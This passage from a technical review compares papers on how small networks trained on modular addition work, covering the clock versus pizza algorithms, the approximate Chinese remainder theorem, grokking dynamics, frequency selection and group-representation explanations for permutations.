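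They reject a specific version of the clock, in which attention does all the multiplying and the neurons receive the point at angle w_k(a + b) already computed. Nanda and colleagues did not claim this, since they attributed the multiplying to attention and the neurons together. The new results therefore conflict more with Zhong and colleagues' account of learned attention than with the original account.

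### The inputs and outputs of a neuron

McCracken and colleagues trained 500 one-layer networks of each type at each of four widths, from 512 to about 16,400 neurons, with p = 59. Some were transformers, with either uniform or learned attention, and others had no attention. In all of them, the pre-activations of most neurons were close to those of a simple neuron, cos(w_k a + φ₁) + cos(w_k b + φ₂). In narrower networks, some neurons also had a weaker wave at a second frequency, but this became less common as the width increased.

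They also trained ten networks at each point on a grid of learning rates and weight-decay settings, and replaced each neuron with its fit. Over much of the grid, none of the ten networks lost accuracy. This is a more demanding test than replacing activations with functions of a + b, because a simple neuron's pre-activation doesn't contain the sum. The network can only get the right answer if ReLU and the output weights do the remaining computation. But the test measures accuracy, so it could miss a small product term that only increases the margin.

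*Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* contrasts these results with the degree-2 fits from 2023, but the two sets of fits describe different quantities. Nanda and colleagues fitted polynomials to the neurons' activations after ReLU, while McCracken and colleagues fitted waves to the pre-activations. Both fits can be accurate for the same neuron, since a degree-2 polynomial closely fits a simple neuron's output, as shown earlier.

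Their accounts of attention are harder to reconcile. In the original network, two heads produce products at k = 35 and k = 52, before the signal reaches the neurons. We estimate from the published attention coefficients that these products account for roughly 20% to 30% of the variance in either head's output, depending on the vector entry. The other two heads add more of the separate waves in a and b, so the products' share of the variance in the neurons' pre-activations should be smaller. A simple-neuron fit could therefore look fairly good even at frequencies where attention multiplies.

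The 2023 analysis found almost no products before the neurons at the other three key frequencies either, so the papers disagree about at most two of the five. Neither 2025 paper reports pre-activation fits for that network.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also acknowledge in an appendix that attention does a little multiplication. In transformers with learned attention, they found some first-layer neurons whose pre-activations combined a simple wave with a second-order term in a + b at the same frequency. They describe attention as a non-linearity too weak to give every neuron such a term. In transformers with several layers, second-order terms are common from the second layer on, but by then the signal has passed through ReLU.

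### A disc, a torus or a circle

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues use the simple-neuron result to work out the shape of a network's representation. The pre-activations of all the neurons that share a frequency form a table, with one row for each of the p² input pairs and one column for each neuron. The rank of this table is the smallest number of quantities whose weighted sums can produce every column.

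By the angle-addition formula, a simple neuron's pre-activation is

cos φ₁ · cos w_k a − sin φ₁ · sin w_k a + cos φ₂ · cos w_k b − sin φ₂ · sin w_k b.

If the two phases are equal in every neuron, this becomes

cos φ · (cos w_k a + cos w_k b) − sin φ · (sin w_k a + sin w_k b).

Only the two bracketed quantities depend on the inputs, so the table has rank 2. These quantities are the coordinates of the sum of the two points, which is twice their midpoint. Over all pairs of inputs, the sums fill a disc, which is the representation the pizza algorithm uses.

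If the phases are independent, all four waves are needed and the table has rank 4. The network then keeps the angles of a and b separate. All possible pairs of angles form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Adding the coordinates for a to those for b maps the torus onto the disc, so the disc contains less information.

In the clock's representation, the two quantities would be cos w_k(a + b) and sin w_k(a + b), and the points would lie on a circle. The theorem rules this out only because it assumes simple neurons. As shown earlier, a sum of a term in a and a term in b can't equal cos w_k(a + b). The case against the clock therefore depends on how well simple neurons describe trained networks.

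The theorem also treats independent phases as the only alternative to equal ones, but real networks can fall in between. Suppose the phases are φ + δ/2 and φ − δ/2. The pre-activation is then

cos(δ/2) · [cos(w_k a + φ) + cos(w_k b + φ)] − sin(δ/2) · [sin(w_k a + φ) − sin(w_k b + φ)].

Only the first bracket belongs to the disc. The disc's share of the variance is cos²(δ/2), which decreases gradually as the phase difference δ grows.

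### Testing the published clock network

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had analysed in detail, Model A (the pizza) and Model B (the clock). They applied principal component analysis to the pre-activations of one group of same-frequency neurons from each network. In both groups, two components explained more than 99% of the variance. In a network without attention that places the two embeddings side by side, four components explained about 25% each, as expected for a torus.

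The 99% figure alone doesn't rule out the clock, because the clock's circle also has two components. But Model B's points fill a disc, including the area near the centre, where a clock would have no points. If the disc accounts for 99% of the variance, δ is typically no more than about 11°, or roughly two of the 59 positions on the circle. This is good evidence that this group of neurons receives something close to the midpoint.

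The activations show the same pattern. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues added up the activations within a group, the totals in both published networks were highest where a and b were equal and fell as the numbers moved apart. The network never computes this total, but the total shows that the group responds weakly when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle. In the side-by-side network, the total barely changed from pair to pair.

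But these results are hard to reconcile with an experiment by Zhong and colleagues, who isolated one circle in Model B and found that its accuracy didn't depend on a − b. A network that uses midpoints should be less accurate when the two points are nearly opposite. Accompanying circles make a pizza network's logits depend less on a − b, but they can't easily explain this result, because isolating one circle should remove them. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues respond to the two measures from the 2023 paper but don't discuss this experiment.

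Model B's gradient symmetricity is only 33%, which is surprising if its neurons receive little more than a sum of two points. A possible explanation, which neither paper tests, is that gradients measure the effect of moving an embedding in any direction, including directions in which the 59 actual embeddings barely differ. A change that increases the attention on a decreases the attention on b, so it could affect the two gradients in opposite ways. The neurons could then receive nearly a midpoint on every real input and still have asymmetric gradients.

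### Phases and holes in many networks

To see whether Model B was typical, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined the phases of neurons in many one-layer networks (703 in total according to the main text, but 703 of each type according to the appendix). For each neuron, they recorded the pair (a, b) that produced the highest activation. A simple neuron responds most strongly when both of its cosines peak, so its two phases are equal if that pair has a = b. They repeated the analysis using the centre of mass of each neuron's response, which depends less on a single value.

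Most of these pairs were close to the line a = b in both kinds of transformer, but they were spread widely in side-by-side networks. The researchers compared the distributions using maximum mean discrepancy, a measure that is 0 for identical distributions. Between transformers with uniform and learned attention, it was 0.0237 for the highest activation and 0.0181 for the centre of mass. The appendix gives 0.0338 and 0.0210 for the same comparisons. By either set of figures, the two kinds of transformer are very similar, though permutation tests found the differences statistically significant.

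The neurons in transformers with uniform attention don't all have equal phases. This is surprising because uniform attention adds the two embeddings, which should treat a and b alike. A likely reason is that these transformers give their answer at the second number, so the path around the attention heads adds the vector for b again.

This test is good evidence against pure clock neurons. A neuron that received cos w_k(a + b) would respond equally strongly to every pair with the same sum, so its highest activation would have no reason to fall near a = b. But the test could miss a neuron that received a mixture of a large simple wave and a smaller product term that peaked at the same sum, because its strongest response would still be on the line a = b. Nanda and colleagues' analysis implies this kind of mixture at two of their key frequencies.

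The last test tells the shapes apart by counting holes. A disc has none, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two independent loops and an enclosed space. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used persistent homology, a method for estimating these counts from a cloud of points, on 100 networks of each type with one, two and three layers. In the first layer, both kinds of transformer mostly had discs, and the side-by-side networks had tori. In later layers, the transformers had discs or circles.

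The method struggles to detect small holes. The researchers say that every disc they checked by hand in the logits was really a ring whose hole the method had missed. This matters less in the first layer, because the hole in a clock's circle would be as wide as the circle itself.

### Do the 2023 measures still separate the networks?

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance don't always distinguish uniform from learned attention, even when they computed gradient symmetricity over every combination of a, b and c. They argue that the two measures mainly detect whether neurons have different phases for a and b.

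Their own figures show that the measures still pick up a difference. The table gives the discrepancies from their appendix, where a "summing" network adds the embeddings without attention:

| Networks compared | Location of highest activation | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform and learned attention | 0.034 | 0.775 | 0.208 |
| Uniform attention and summing | 0.097 | 1.273 | 0.753 |
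| Learned attention and summing | 0.124 | 0.969 | 0.708 |
| Uniform attention and side-by-side | 0.199 | 1.350 | 1.226 |
| Learned attention and side-by-side | 0.172 | 1.236 | 1.099 |

According to the text, these results again show that the two kinds of transformer are close. They are the closest pair in every column, but the appendix describes the 0.775 between them on gradient symmetricity as a "very strong difference". On that measure, learned attention is nearly as far from uniform attention as from a summing network. The appendix also concludes that both kinds of transformer are far from vector addition, which is odd because the main text describes their representation as a vector-addition disc.

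So the 2023 finding that learned attention changes how networks respond to their inputs still holds. The inference that this change reflects a separate algorithm is weaker, because side-by-side networks can also have low gradient symmetricity, and they have no attention to do the multiplying. A low score shows that a network treats a and b differently, but not that it multiplies their sines and cosines.

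Differences in training also limit the comparison with the original network:

| | Nanda and colleagues | Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, learned attention |
|---|---|---|
| Modulus | 113 | 59 |
| Share of pairs used for training | 30% | 90% |
| Neurons | 512 | 1,024 (512 in one caption) |
| Pairs per update | All training pairs | 59 |
| Optimiser | AdamW | Adam |
| Regularisation setting | Weight decay of 1 | L2 penalty of 0.000025 |

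The two regularisation settings aren't on the same scale, because AdamW shrinks the weights directly while an L2 penalty acts through the gradient. The number of neurons could matter too. Zhong and colleagues found that wider networks were more likely to use the pizza algorithm, and McCracken and colleagues found that the simple-neuron description fits wider networks better. These trends make it risky to draw conclusions about the original network from networks with twice as many neurons, though they don't show that the original used the clock algorithm.

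Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also used different learning rates and L2 penalties for networks with uniform attention and networks with learned attention, so the two groups differ in more than attention. The analysis of the published Model B avoids these problems, but it covers only one network.

### The approximate Chinese remainder theorem

McCracken and colleagues also propose a description that covers both the clock and the pizza. It starts from the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us replace one calculation with several smaller ones when the modulus is a product of numbers that share no factors. To find 5 + 5 modulo 6, for example, we can add modulo 2 and modulo 3 separately. Modulo 2, the sum is 1 + 1 = 0, so the answer is 0, 2 or 4. Modulo 3, it is 2 + 2 = 1, so the answer is 1 or 4. The answer must therefore be 4, the only number in both lists.

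These sets are called cosets, and each one contains all the numbers with the same remainder. Some waves have the same value at every member of a coset. With p = 6, for example, the wave of frequency 3 has the same value at 0, 2 and 4, so a neuron with that frequency responds equally to all three.

A prime modulus p can't be split into smaller moduli, so every frequency puts the numbers at p different points, but some of those points are close together. McCracken and colleagues compare frequency 11 at moduli of 66 and 67. With 66, numbers that are 6 apart land on the same point, so a number's position on the circle depends only on its remainder modulo 6. With 67, numbers that are 6 apart land on neighbouring points, about 5.4° apart, and a neuron responds to them almost as if they had the same remainder.

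McCracken and colleagues call a run of neighbouring points on such a circle an approximate coset. To find a number's neighbours, we add and subtract a step size d, chosen so that k · d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. (This works for any k when p is prime.) Take 5 + 4 modulo 7 again, where the answer is 2:

| Frequency | Step size d | Approximate coset around 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1, 2, 3 |
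| 2 | 4 | 5, 2, 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 4, 2, 0 |

Only 2 is in all three. A network gets a similar effect by adding up the scores from several circles, though it doesn't make a strict yes-or-no choice. The number of circles needed grows with the logarithm of p, and so does the maximum number of moduli the exact theorem could need.

### Evidence for the common description

McCracken and colleagues first expected networks with composite moduli to use the exact theorem, and so to favour frequencies that produce exact cosets. They trained networks without attention from 100,000 random starting points with p = 91 (7 · 13), and did the same with the prime 89. In both cases, all frequencies were about equally common. They therefore proposed that networks use approximate cosets whether or not exact ones are available.

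Across 5,000 networks trained with p = 66, however, every type favoured frequencies with exact cosets. The networks also needed fewer neurons for some of these frequencies. McCracken and colleagues say this supports their account too, because it suggests that networks approximate the exact theorem.

Both results, a preference for exact cosets and the absence of one, are compatible with approximate cosets, so the description predicts little and counting frequencies is a weak test of it. The main theorem about approximate cosets has a similar limitation. It states that simple neurons activate only on approximate cosets, but any sinusoidal function has this property, as noted in the proof. Once we know that each neuron follows a single wave, approximate cosets help us picture the computation but add little new information about it.

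With p = 91, a network that had learned frequency 2 was less likely to have learned 1 or 4. McCracken and colleagues compare this to the exact theorem's requirement that the smaller moduli share no factors. The pattern also makes sense in terms of margins, because a wrong answer very close to the right one on one circle is still fairly close when all the angles double, so the second circle does little to separate the two answers.

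### Are these the same algorithm?

The two 2025 papers make different claims. McCracken and colleagues claim only that clocks and pizzas follow the same overall strategy, and allow that they may compute their waves in different ways. This claim is compatible with clocks existing, because an ideal clock, like a pizza, gives the highest scores to the approximate coset around the right answer. Evidence for the approximate Chinese remainder theorem therefore can't rule out that networks use the clock algorithm.

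Part of the disagreement is about the word "algorithm". McCracken and colleagues use it for the whole network's strategy, and note that earlier papers used it for what the network does at a single frequency. They refer to the neuroscientist David Marr's levels of analysis, which distinguish the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also describe all their networks as computing the same map, from the torus of input pairs to the circle of answers. This map is the clock's angle-addition formula, but here the formula describes how the output relates to the input, not the operations in between. In that sense, a pizza network also computes the clock's formula approximately, as would any network that turned points on a circle into the right point for the sum.

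This broad description explains why different networks have similar logits and learn similar numbers of frequencies, but it leaves out differences that affect their answers. In a network with a disc, one circle gives a weak signal when a and b are nearly opposite, which doesn't happen in a network with a torus. To predict which sums will fail after deleting a circle, a researcher needs to know which representation the network uses.

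On the evidence so far, the neurons in many transformers with learned attention receive something much closer to the pizza algorithm's midpoint than to the clock algorithm's finished sum. This contradicts the idea that learned attention usually does the clock algorithm's multiplication by itself. It is consistent with the finding that the neurons' outputs contain the sine and cosine of w_k(a + b), but it doesn't show how much attention contributed in the original network.

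Papers from 2026 haven't settled whether trained networks ever use the clock algorithm. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* independently supports the account of how ReLU neurons add, but its network sums the embeddings first, so its neurons have equal phases by design. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, which adapts the task to several artificial languages, still says that the original network uses the clock algorithm.

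In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) trained a network on multiplication modulo 113, which becomes addition when the numbers are renamed, with Nanda and colleagues' architecture and training settings. Nguyen concluded that the network uses the clock's trigonometric identities, partly because the neurons' activations form diagonal stripes when the numbers are in the right order. The study doesn't report fits to the pre-activations, but the stripes could still help to decide whether the network uses the clock. A simple neuron's output contains equal amounts of cos w_k(a + b) and cos w_k(a − b), so if the outputs of Nguyen's neurons contained much more of the first, the neurons would have to be doing something that simple neurons can't.

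## Does the explanation account for how the network learns?

Most of the evidence so far comes from finished networks, but researchers can also test an explanation against the training run. If the finished network adds by combining waves, those waves must have grown during training. Researchers who know which waves to look for should be able to see them before the network groks.

Nanda and colleagues looked for them with two measures adapted from their ablations of the finished network. To calculate the restricted loss, they keep only the cos w_k(a + b) and sin w_k(a + b) terms at the five key frequencies in the logits, plus a constant. To calculate the excluded loss, they instead delete the key frequencies and measure the loss on the training pairs.

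The lookup table from earlier, which stores only the training answers, has logits that contain all the frequencies in small amounts, so deleting five of them barely raises the loss. Its excluded loss would be about 4 · 10⁻⁷, and its restricted loss about 4.2, not much better than guessing (4.73). By contrast, a network whose logits consist only of large waves at the key frequencies would have an excluded loss of 4.73 and a restricted loss close to zero.

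Tracking both measures through training, Nanda and colleagues found three phases:

| Phase | Updates | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

During the middle phase, the training loss stays flat while the excluded loss rises, so the network still fits its training pairs but relies increasingly on the key frequencies. Test accuracy jumps only during cleanup. Until then, leftover memorisation probably obscures the waves' effect on the test pairs. The restricted loss reveals this effect because it is computed with everything except the waves removed.

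Other measurements fit this account. The sum of the squared weights falls smoothly during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup, as we'd expect if weight decay were removing the memorised answers. The embeddings and the neuron-logit map also quickly concentrate on fewer frequencies during cleanup.

A small early fall in the restricted loss would prove little, because the lookup table also scores slightly better than guessing. The phases also can't show whether the network uses the clock or the pizza algorithm, because the pizza algorithm's logits contain the same waves in a + b. The phases do support the claim that the waves grow gradually, whichever algorithm produces them.

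### Measuring progress without the finished network

Calculating either loss requires the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues read off the finished network. Networks trained from other starting points used different frequencies, so nobody could have used these losses to follow this run during training. Nanda and colleagues used them to describe the transition afterwards, but didn't predict when it would happen and say they have no general way to do so.

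Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, use a measure that doesn't require the key frequencies. They average each neuron's activation over all pairs with the same sum, then calculate the share of the activations' total variance that remains. This share, called the Fourier fraction, is 1 if every neuron responds only to a + b. A very good network can score much lower. The squaring neurons described earlier also produce waves in a − b, 2a and 2b, which limit their Fourier fraction to 0.4.

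Their second measure tests whether the neurons already carry enough information to add. At intervals during training, they fit a new linear output layer to the current activations, using only the training pairs, and test it on the held-out pairs. The network never uses this layer, so it doesn't affect training.

Their main experiment used 20 networks with p = 31, one layer of 512 ReLU neurons and 80% of the table for training. They fixed the period they would examine, updates 4,500 to 12,000, before starting these runs. During that period:

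- every network got all its training pairs right, and its training loss varied by less than 8%;
- held-out accuracy rose from zero to between 91.7% and 98.4%;
- the Fourier fraction rose from about 0.02 to about 0.12;
- the newly fitted output layer reached 90% accuracy by update 6,500, while the networks themselves took until at least update 9,631.

The training loss was flat at about 1.5, which corresponds to a typical probability of only 22% for the right answer. The network still picks the right answer if every other answer has a lower probability. So a flat loss doesn't mean that a network has stopped learning, even when the loss is well above its minimum.

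The training method helps produce this result. Apart from weight decay, each update moves the weights by a fixed distance, however small the gradient, so the weights keep moving when the loss is flat. The result also depends on the settings. In separate one-layer runs judged by a stricter standard, 9 of 10 networks passed at p = 23 and 4 of 10 at p = 31, but none passed at 47, 61 or 101. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also prove that learning on a flat loss is possible, but only from specially constructed starting weights. One of their two theorems requires more than 515,000 neurons at p = 101.

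The researchers then trained ten one-layer transformers, laid out like the original, on 20% of the addition table for p = 113. A network that has memorised 5 + 3 can use it to answer 3 + 5, so they also separately scored the held-out pairs whose mirror images were not in the training set. All ten networks generalised while their training loss rose, by a median of 33%. That rise depended on a scaling factor for the logits that shrank slowly during training. When the researchers held the factor fixed, the training loss fell as the networks generalised.

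In these transformers, the newly fitted output layer lagged behind the network. When the researchers restricted the layer to the eight frequencies that were strongest on the training pairs at that point in training, it reached 50% held-out accuracy a median of 700 updates before the network did. Restricting the network's own logits to the same eight frequencies gave about the same lead over the unrestricted network.

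That last test is close to a restricted loss that a researcher could calculate during training. It gives some advance warning of the transition but doesn't predict when it will happen. The warning is much shorter than the 8,000 updates of circuit formation in the original run, though the two aren't strictly comparable, because the warning is a lead in accuracy and the 8,000 updates are the length of a phase.

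### Why weight decay favours a general solution

Hidden progress doesn't explain why training replaces one working solution with another. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks didn't grok without weight decay or some other regularisation, and took much longer with less weight decay. With enough data, the networks generalised without a delay, as Power and colleagues had also found.

In 2023, Varma and colleagues proposed an explanation based on what they call circuit efficiency. A mechanism is efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. Once a network fits its training data, it can still reduce the loss by increasing its logits, but weight decay penalises the larger weights this requires. The network can therefore reduce the sum of the loss and the weight penalty by shifting from a less efficient mechanism to a more efficient one, even if both already get every training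 pair right.

A memorising mechanism has to store every training pair, so it becomes less efficient as the training set grows. A mechanism that adds doesn't need to change as pairs are included, so there should be a critical dataset size above which it is more efficient than memorising. Grokking also requires the network to learn the memorising mechanism faster than the adding one, because otherwise there would be no delay before it generalises.

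Varma and colleagues illustrated this with a simulation of two lookup tables. One was right on every pair, while the other was right on the training pairs and confidently wrong on the test pairs. Gradient descent adjusted only the strength of each table. When the correct table needed smaller weights to give equally confident answers but was learned more slowly, test loss fell late, as in grokking. When it needed larger weights, test loss never fell. When both tables were learned equally fast, there was no delay.

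The simulation has the assumptions built in, so it shows only that they are sufficient. The predictions for real networks are stronger evidence. Varma and colleagues predicted that a network that had already grokked would stop generalising if they continued training it on a dataset below the critical size. They observed this and called it ungrokking. They also predicted that a network trained on a dataset near the critical size might improve late but only partly, and found one that settled at 83% test accuracy.

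This account explains the change from memorising to generalising, but it would apply equally well to any efficient general method, whether or not that method used waves.

### Why the efficient solution consists of waves

The theorem Morwani and colleagues proved in 2023 does concern waves. They showed that a network of squaring neurons gets the largest margin for weights of a given size when each neuron uses one frequency and the neurons together use all the frequencies. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan note that this result is for the whole addition table.

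We can see part of the reason from the formula for a squaring neuron. If its input weights are a wave of size α and its output weights are a wave of size β at the same frequency, its useful contribution to the right answer's score is proportional to α²β. Splitting the weights equally between two frequencies, while keeping their total sum of squares the same, shrinks each α and β by a factor of √2. Each frequency then contributes 1/(2√2) as much as the single frequency did, and the two together contribute about 71% as much. A neuron therefore contributes more when it concentrates its weights on one frequency.

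Spreading the neurons over all the frequencies then gives the best margin, as the table for p = 7 showed. But the theorem uses an unusual measure of the weights' size instead of the sum of squares that ordinary weight decay penalises. It also describes the best solution without showing how or when training reaches it.

### How a neuron gets its frequency

If every frequency is equally good, something else must determine which one each neuron learns. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (February 2026) attributes the outcome to the random starting weights and calls the process a lottery ticket mechanism.

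A neuron's starting weights are random, so they contain a little of every frequency. At each frequency, the input weights have a size α and a phase φ, and the output weights have a size β and a phase ψ. As shown earlier, trained neurons have an output phase of 2φ. If the starting phases don't match, the useful contribution is smaller, and is proportional to

α²β · cos(2φ − ψ).

Training therefore increases α at a rate proportional to αβ · cos(2φ − ψ). A wave that is already large and has nearly matching phases grows faster than the others.

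Small differences quickly become large ones under this kind of growth. Suppose the phases match and α and β grow together, so that the growth rate is proportional to the square of the wave's size. If one frequency starts at 0.11 and another at 0.10, the second is only at about 0.9 when the first reaches 5, so a 10% lead has become more than fivefold. The paper proves that the frequency with the largest starting size and the smallest phase mismatch comes to dominate the neuron.

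This goes further than the margin theorem because it describes the path of training under the standard loss. Researchers could also use it to predict a neuron's frequency before training starts. But most of the theory is for squaring neurons, and the main experiments train on the whole table, which leaves no held-out pairs, so those networks can't grok. For networks trained on only part of the table, the paper describes a noisier version of the same competition during memorisation, followed by two stages in which weight decay removes the noise and the network generalises.

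Competition within each neuron also can't fully explain the frequencies in the original transformer. If each of its 512 neurons had settled independently on one of 56 frequencies, each frequency would have about nine neurons. Instead, 433 neurons share five frequencies. All the neurons depend on the same embeddings, so one neuron's growth can affect the waves available to the rest. McCracken and colleagues found that adding a learned embedding cuts the number of frequencies to a handful, which also suggests that the neurons affect which frequencies the others learn.

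### Which layer becomes circular first?

In *Beyond Neural Collapse*, Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026) argue that the circles form first in the output weights and then spread back to the embeddings.

The output weights receive more training signal than the embeddings. Every training pair affects the output weights for every answer, but only the embeddings of the two numbers it contains. In the original network, each number appears in only about 68 of the 3,830 training pairs.

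The output weights also limit how the embeddings can change, because the loss affects the embeddings only through those weights. If the weights lie in a plane, the gradient that reaches the layer below also lies in that plane. Tan and colleagues treat the step from the embeddings to this layer as approximately linear. Under that approximation, the embeddings can learn only in a matching plane, and weight decay shrinks any part of them outside it.

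This argument is mainly theoretical. Tan and colleagues take the order from earlier studies instead of measuring when each layer becomes circular. In the original network, the embeddings and the neuron-logit map both became sharply concentrated on a few frequencies during cleanup. Their timing could still have differed, but this isn't clear evidence that it did.

The theory also assumes a single circle. Tan and colleagues report that the output weights of their network with p = 97 effectively have two dimensions, whereas the original network's neuron-logit map has ten, two for each of its five circles. To explain why their network learns a circle, they compare it with a simplex, an arrangement in 96 dimensions that keeps all 97 answers equally far apart. The simplex has a slightly lower loss, but they show that weight decay can penalise the many extra dimensions it needs. The penalty is the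 sum of the weight matrix's singular values, which measure the matrix's size in each independent direction.

At a penalty strength of about 0.00286, the circle and the simplex have the same total cost. We can extend the calculation to five circles:

| Arrangement | Dimensions | Loss above the simplex | Sum of singular values | Loss above the simplex plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | 96 | 0 | 96.5 | 0.28 |
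| One circle | 2 | 0.24 | 13.9 | 0.28 |
| Five circles | 10 | 0.05 | 31.1 | 0.14 |

At this penalty strength, five circles have half the total loss of either alternative. One circle has a lower total loss than five only when the penalty is nearly four times as strong. So the argument explains why a network should learn a few circles rather than a simplex, but not why it should learn exactly one circle.

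### Removing the delay

If we understand what causes the delay, we should be able to remove it by changing the network before training. Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, tried this with transformers at p = 113, trained on 30% of the table. One change forces the vector that carries information through the network to have a length of 1 at every stage, and fixes the lengths of the output weight vectors. The network then can't increase its logits by making these vectors longer.

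The table shows the average number of updates before the networks generalised, over ten starting points for each entry. The standard networks use LayerNorm, a common method of rescaling vectors that still lets the network learn their size:

| Network | Learning rate 0.0001 | Learning rate 0.0006 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, weight decay of 1 | 54,160 | 7,800 |
| Fixed length, weight decay of 1 | 2,400 | 1,560 |
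| Fixed length, no weight decay | 2,480 | 820 |
| Fixed length, no weight decay, some waves in the starting embeddings | 2,100 | 711 |

Fixing the vectors' lengths removed most of the delay, and the networks no longer needed weight decay. This supports the idea that growth in these lengths helps networks to memorise, though fixing them also affects training in other ways. Networks with fixed lengths failed to generalise at all on a table of permutations, so the method doesn't work for every task.

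The last row is relevant to the order in which the layers learn. Yildirim set ten of the 128 embedding dimensions to waves at five frequencies before training, and at the lower learning rate this reduced training by only 380 updates. We'd expect a larger reduction if forming circular embeddings were the slow step. The result is compatible with the claim that embeddings follow the output weights, but it comes from networks that already learn quickly.

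The standard networks also provide a rough check on theories of when grokking happens. Yildirim cites a result by Truong and colleagues in which the delay before generalisation is inversely proportional to the rate at which weight decay shrinks the weights. Raising the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.0006 makes that shrinkage six times as fast, and the standard networks generalised about seven times as early. But a higher learning rate also speeds up the rest of training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of weight decay. The formula also requires the size of the weights after grokking, so it can't predict the delay without an estimate of that size.

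Yildirim also fixed the attention weights so that every token counts equally. Standard networks then reached 100% test accuracy from all ten starting points, apparently without the usual delay. Yildirim suggests that extra freedom slows networks down by letting them memorise, and describes the pizza algorithm as an example of such memorisation. This conflicts with Zhong and colleagues' findings that pizza networks get held-out sums right and that uniform attention usually produces them. The faster learning with uniform attention is therefore no evidence that these networks avoided the pizza algorithm, and they may well have learned it.

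## What happened when the explanation was extended to other groups?

Modular addition is an example of a mathematical group, and networks can learn the tables of other groups too. Three teams trained nearly identical networks on the group of rearrangements of five objects and gave three different explanations of how the networks work. The dispute matters for the clock algorithm because the first explanation generalises it and relies on the same kinds of evidence.

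A group is a set with a rule that combines any two elements into an element of the same set. The rule must be associative, meaning that (ab)c equals a(bc). One element, the identity, leaves every element it is combined with unchanged, and each element has an inverse that combines with it to give the identity. Addition modulo p gives a cyclic group, in which the identity is 0 and the inverse of a is −a.

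### Rearranging three objects

A permutation is a rearrangement, and the permutations of three objects form a group with six elements. We combine two permutations by doing one after the other, and ab means doing b first, then a. Suppose a swaps the first and second places, b swaps the first and third, and the objects start in the order XYZ. Then b gives ZYX, which a turns into YZX, so ab gives YZX. But ba gives ZXY, so the order of the inputs matters, unlike in addition.

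Two of the six permutations, XYZ and YXZ, leave Z in third place. They form a subgroup, a smaller group inside the whole. If we apply either one and then some fixed permutation, Z ends up in the same place either way. The two results form a coset of the subgroup, and there are three such cosets, one for each place Z can end up. If we apply the fixed permutation first instead, both results have the same object in third place. These pairs are also cosets, so a subgroup can have two different sets of cosets.

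A representation assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. For permutations, we can put a 1 in row i and column j if the object in place j moves to place i, and a 0 everywhere else:

| Permutation | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 1 0 | 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 |
| b | 0 0 1 | 0 1 0 | 1 0 0 |
| ab | 0 1 0 | 0 0 1 | 1 0 0 |

Multiplying the first matrix by the second gives the third. The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, and here that sum is the number of objects that stay in place.

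None of these matrices changes a list of three equal numbers. Removing this unchanged part leaves 2×2 matrices that rotate or reflect an equilateral triangle whose corners stand for the three places. This representation can't be split into smaller ones, so it is called irreducible. For n objects, the same procedure gives matrices with n − 1 rows, known as the standard representation. Another representation, the sign representation, assigns each permutation a single number, which is 1 if the permutation takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number.

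The irreducible representations behind modular addition are rotations. At frequency k, the matrix for a has rows (cos w_k a, −sin w_k a) and (sin w_k a, cos w_k a), and it rotates the circle by w_k a. Multiplying the matrices for a and b gives a rotation by w_k(a + b), and the angle-addition formulas give the entries of the product. A network's key frequencies therefore correspond to the representations it uses.

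### Multiplying matrices

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks use representations to combine the elements of any finite group. Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Look up the matrices M(a) and M(b).
2. Multiply them to get M(ab).
3. Give each possible answer c the trace of M(ab) · M(c)⁻¹ as its score.

The score is highest when c = ab, because the product in step 3 is then the identity matrix, which has the largest trace. No other answer scores as high if different elements have different matrices. The sign alone is not enough, because it gives many elements the same matrix. For modular addition, the score is 2 cos w_k(a + b − c), twice the clock algorithm's score.

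The main network learned to compose two permutations, a and b, drawn from the 120 permutations of five objects. It has no attention, and each of its 128 ReLU neurons adds a value that depends on a to a value that depends on b, so any multiplication has to come from the ReLU and the output weights.

Chughtai and colleagues found that the traces of the sign and standard representations explain 84.8% of the variance in the logits. The same two representations explain nearly all the variance in the embeddings, which use only 17 of 120 possible dimensions. Of the 128 neurons, 119 respond to the standard representation, 7 respond to the sign representation, and 2 are always off. Deleting the part of the neuron activations that depends on M(ab), the standard representation's matrix for ab, raised the loss from 2.38 · 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, well above the 4.79 for guessing. Replacing the neurons with the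 entries of M(ab) lowered the loss by 70%, but that test is limited because M(ab) already contains the answer.

They then trained networks on seven groups, with four random starting points for each. The table shows the averages for networks without attention:

| Group | Neuron variance explained by M(ab) | Test loss | Loss with only the algorithm's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 113 | 12.0% | 1.63 · 10⁻⁵ | 6.88 · 10⁻³ |
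| Addition modulo 118 | 13.3% | 5.39 · 10⁻⁶ | 3.60 · 10⁻³ |
| Symmetries of a 59-sided polygon | 12.4% | 6.34 · 10⁻⁶ | 1.60 · 10⁻⁶ |
| Symmetries of a 61-sided polygon | 12.5% | 1.79 · 10⁻⁵ | 1.69 · 10⁻⁶ |
| Permutations of five objects | 12.1% | 1.02 · 10⁻⁵ | 2.21 · 10⁻⁷ |
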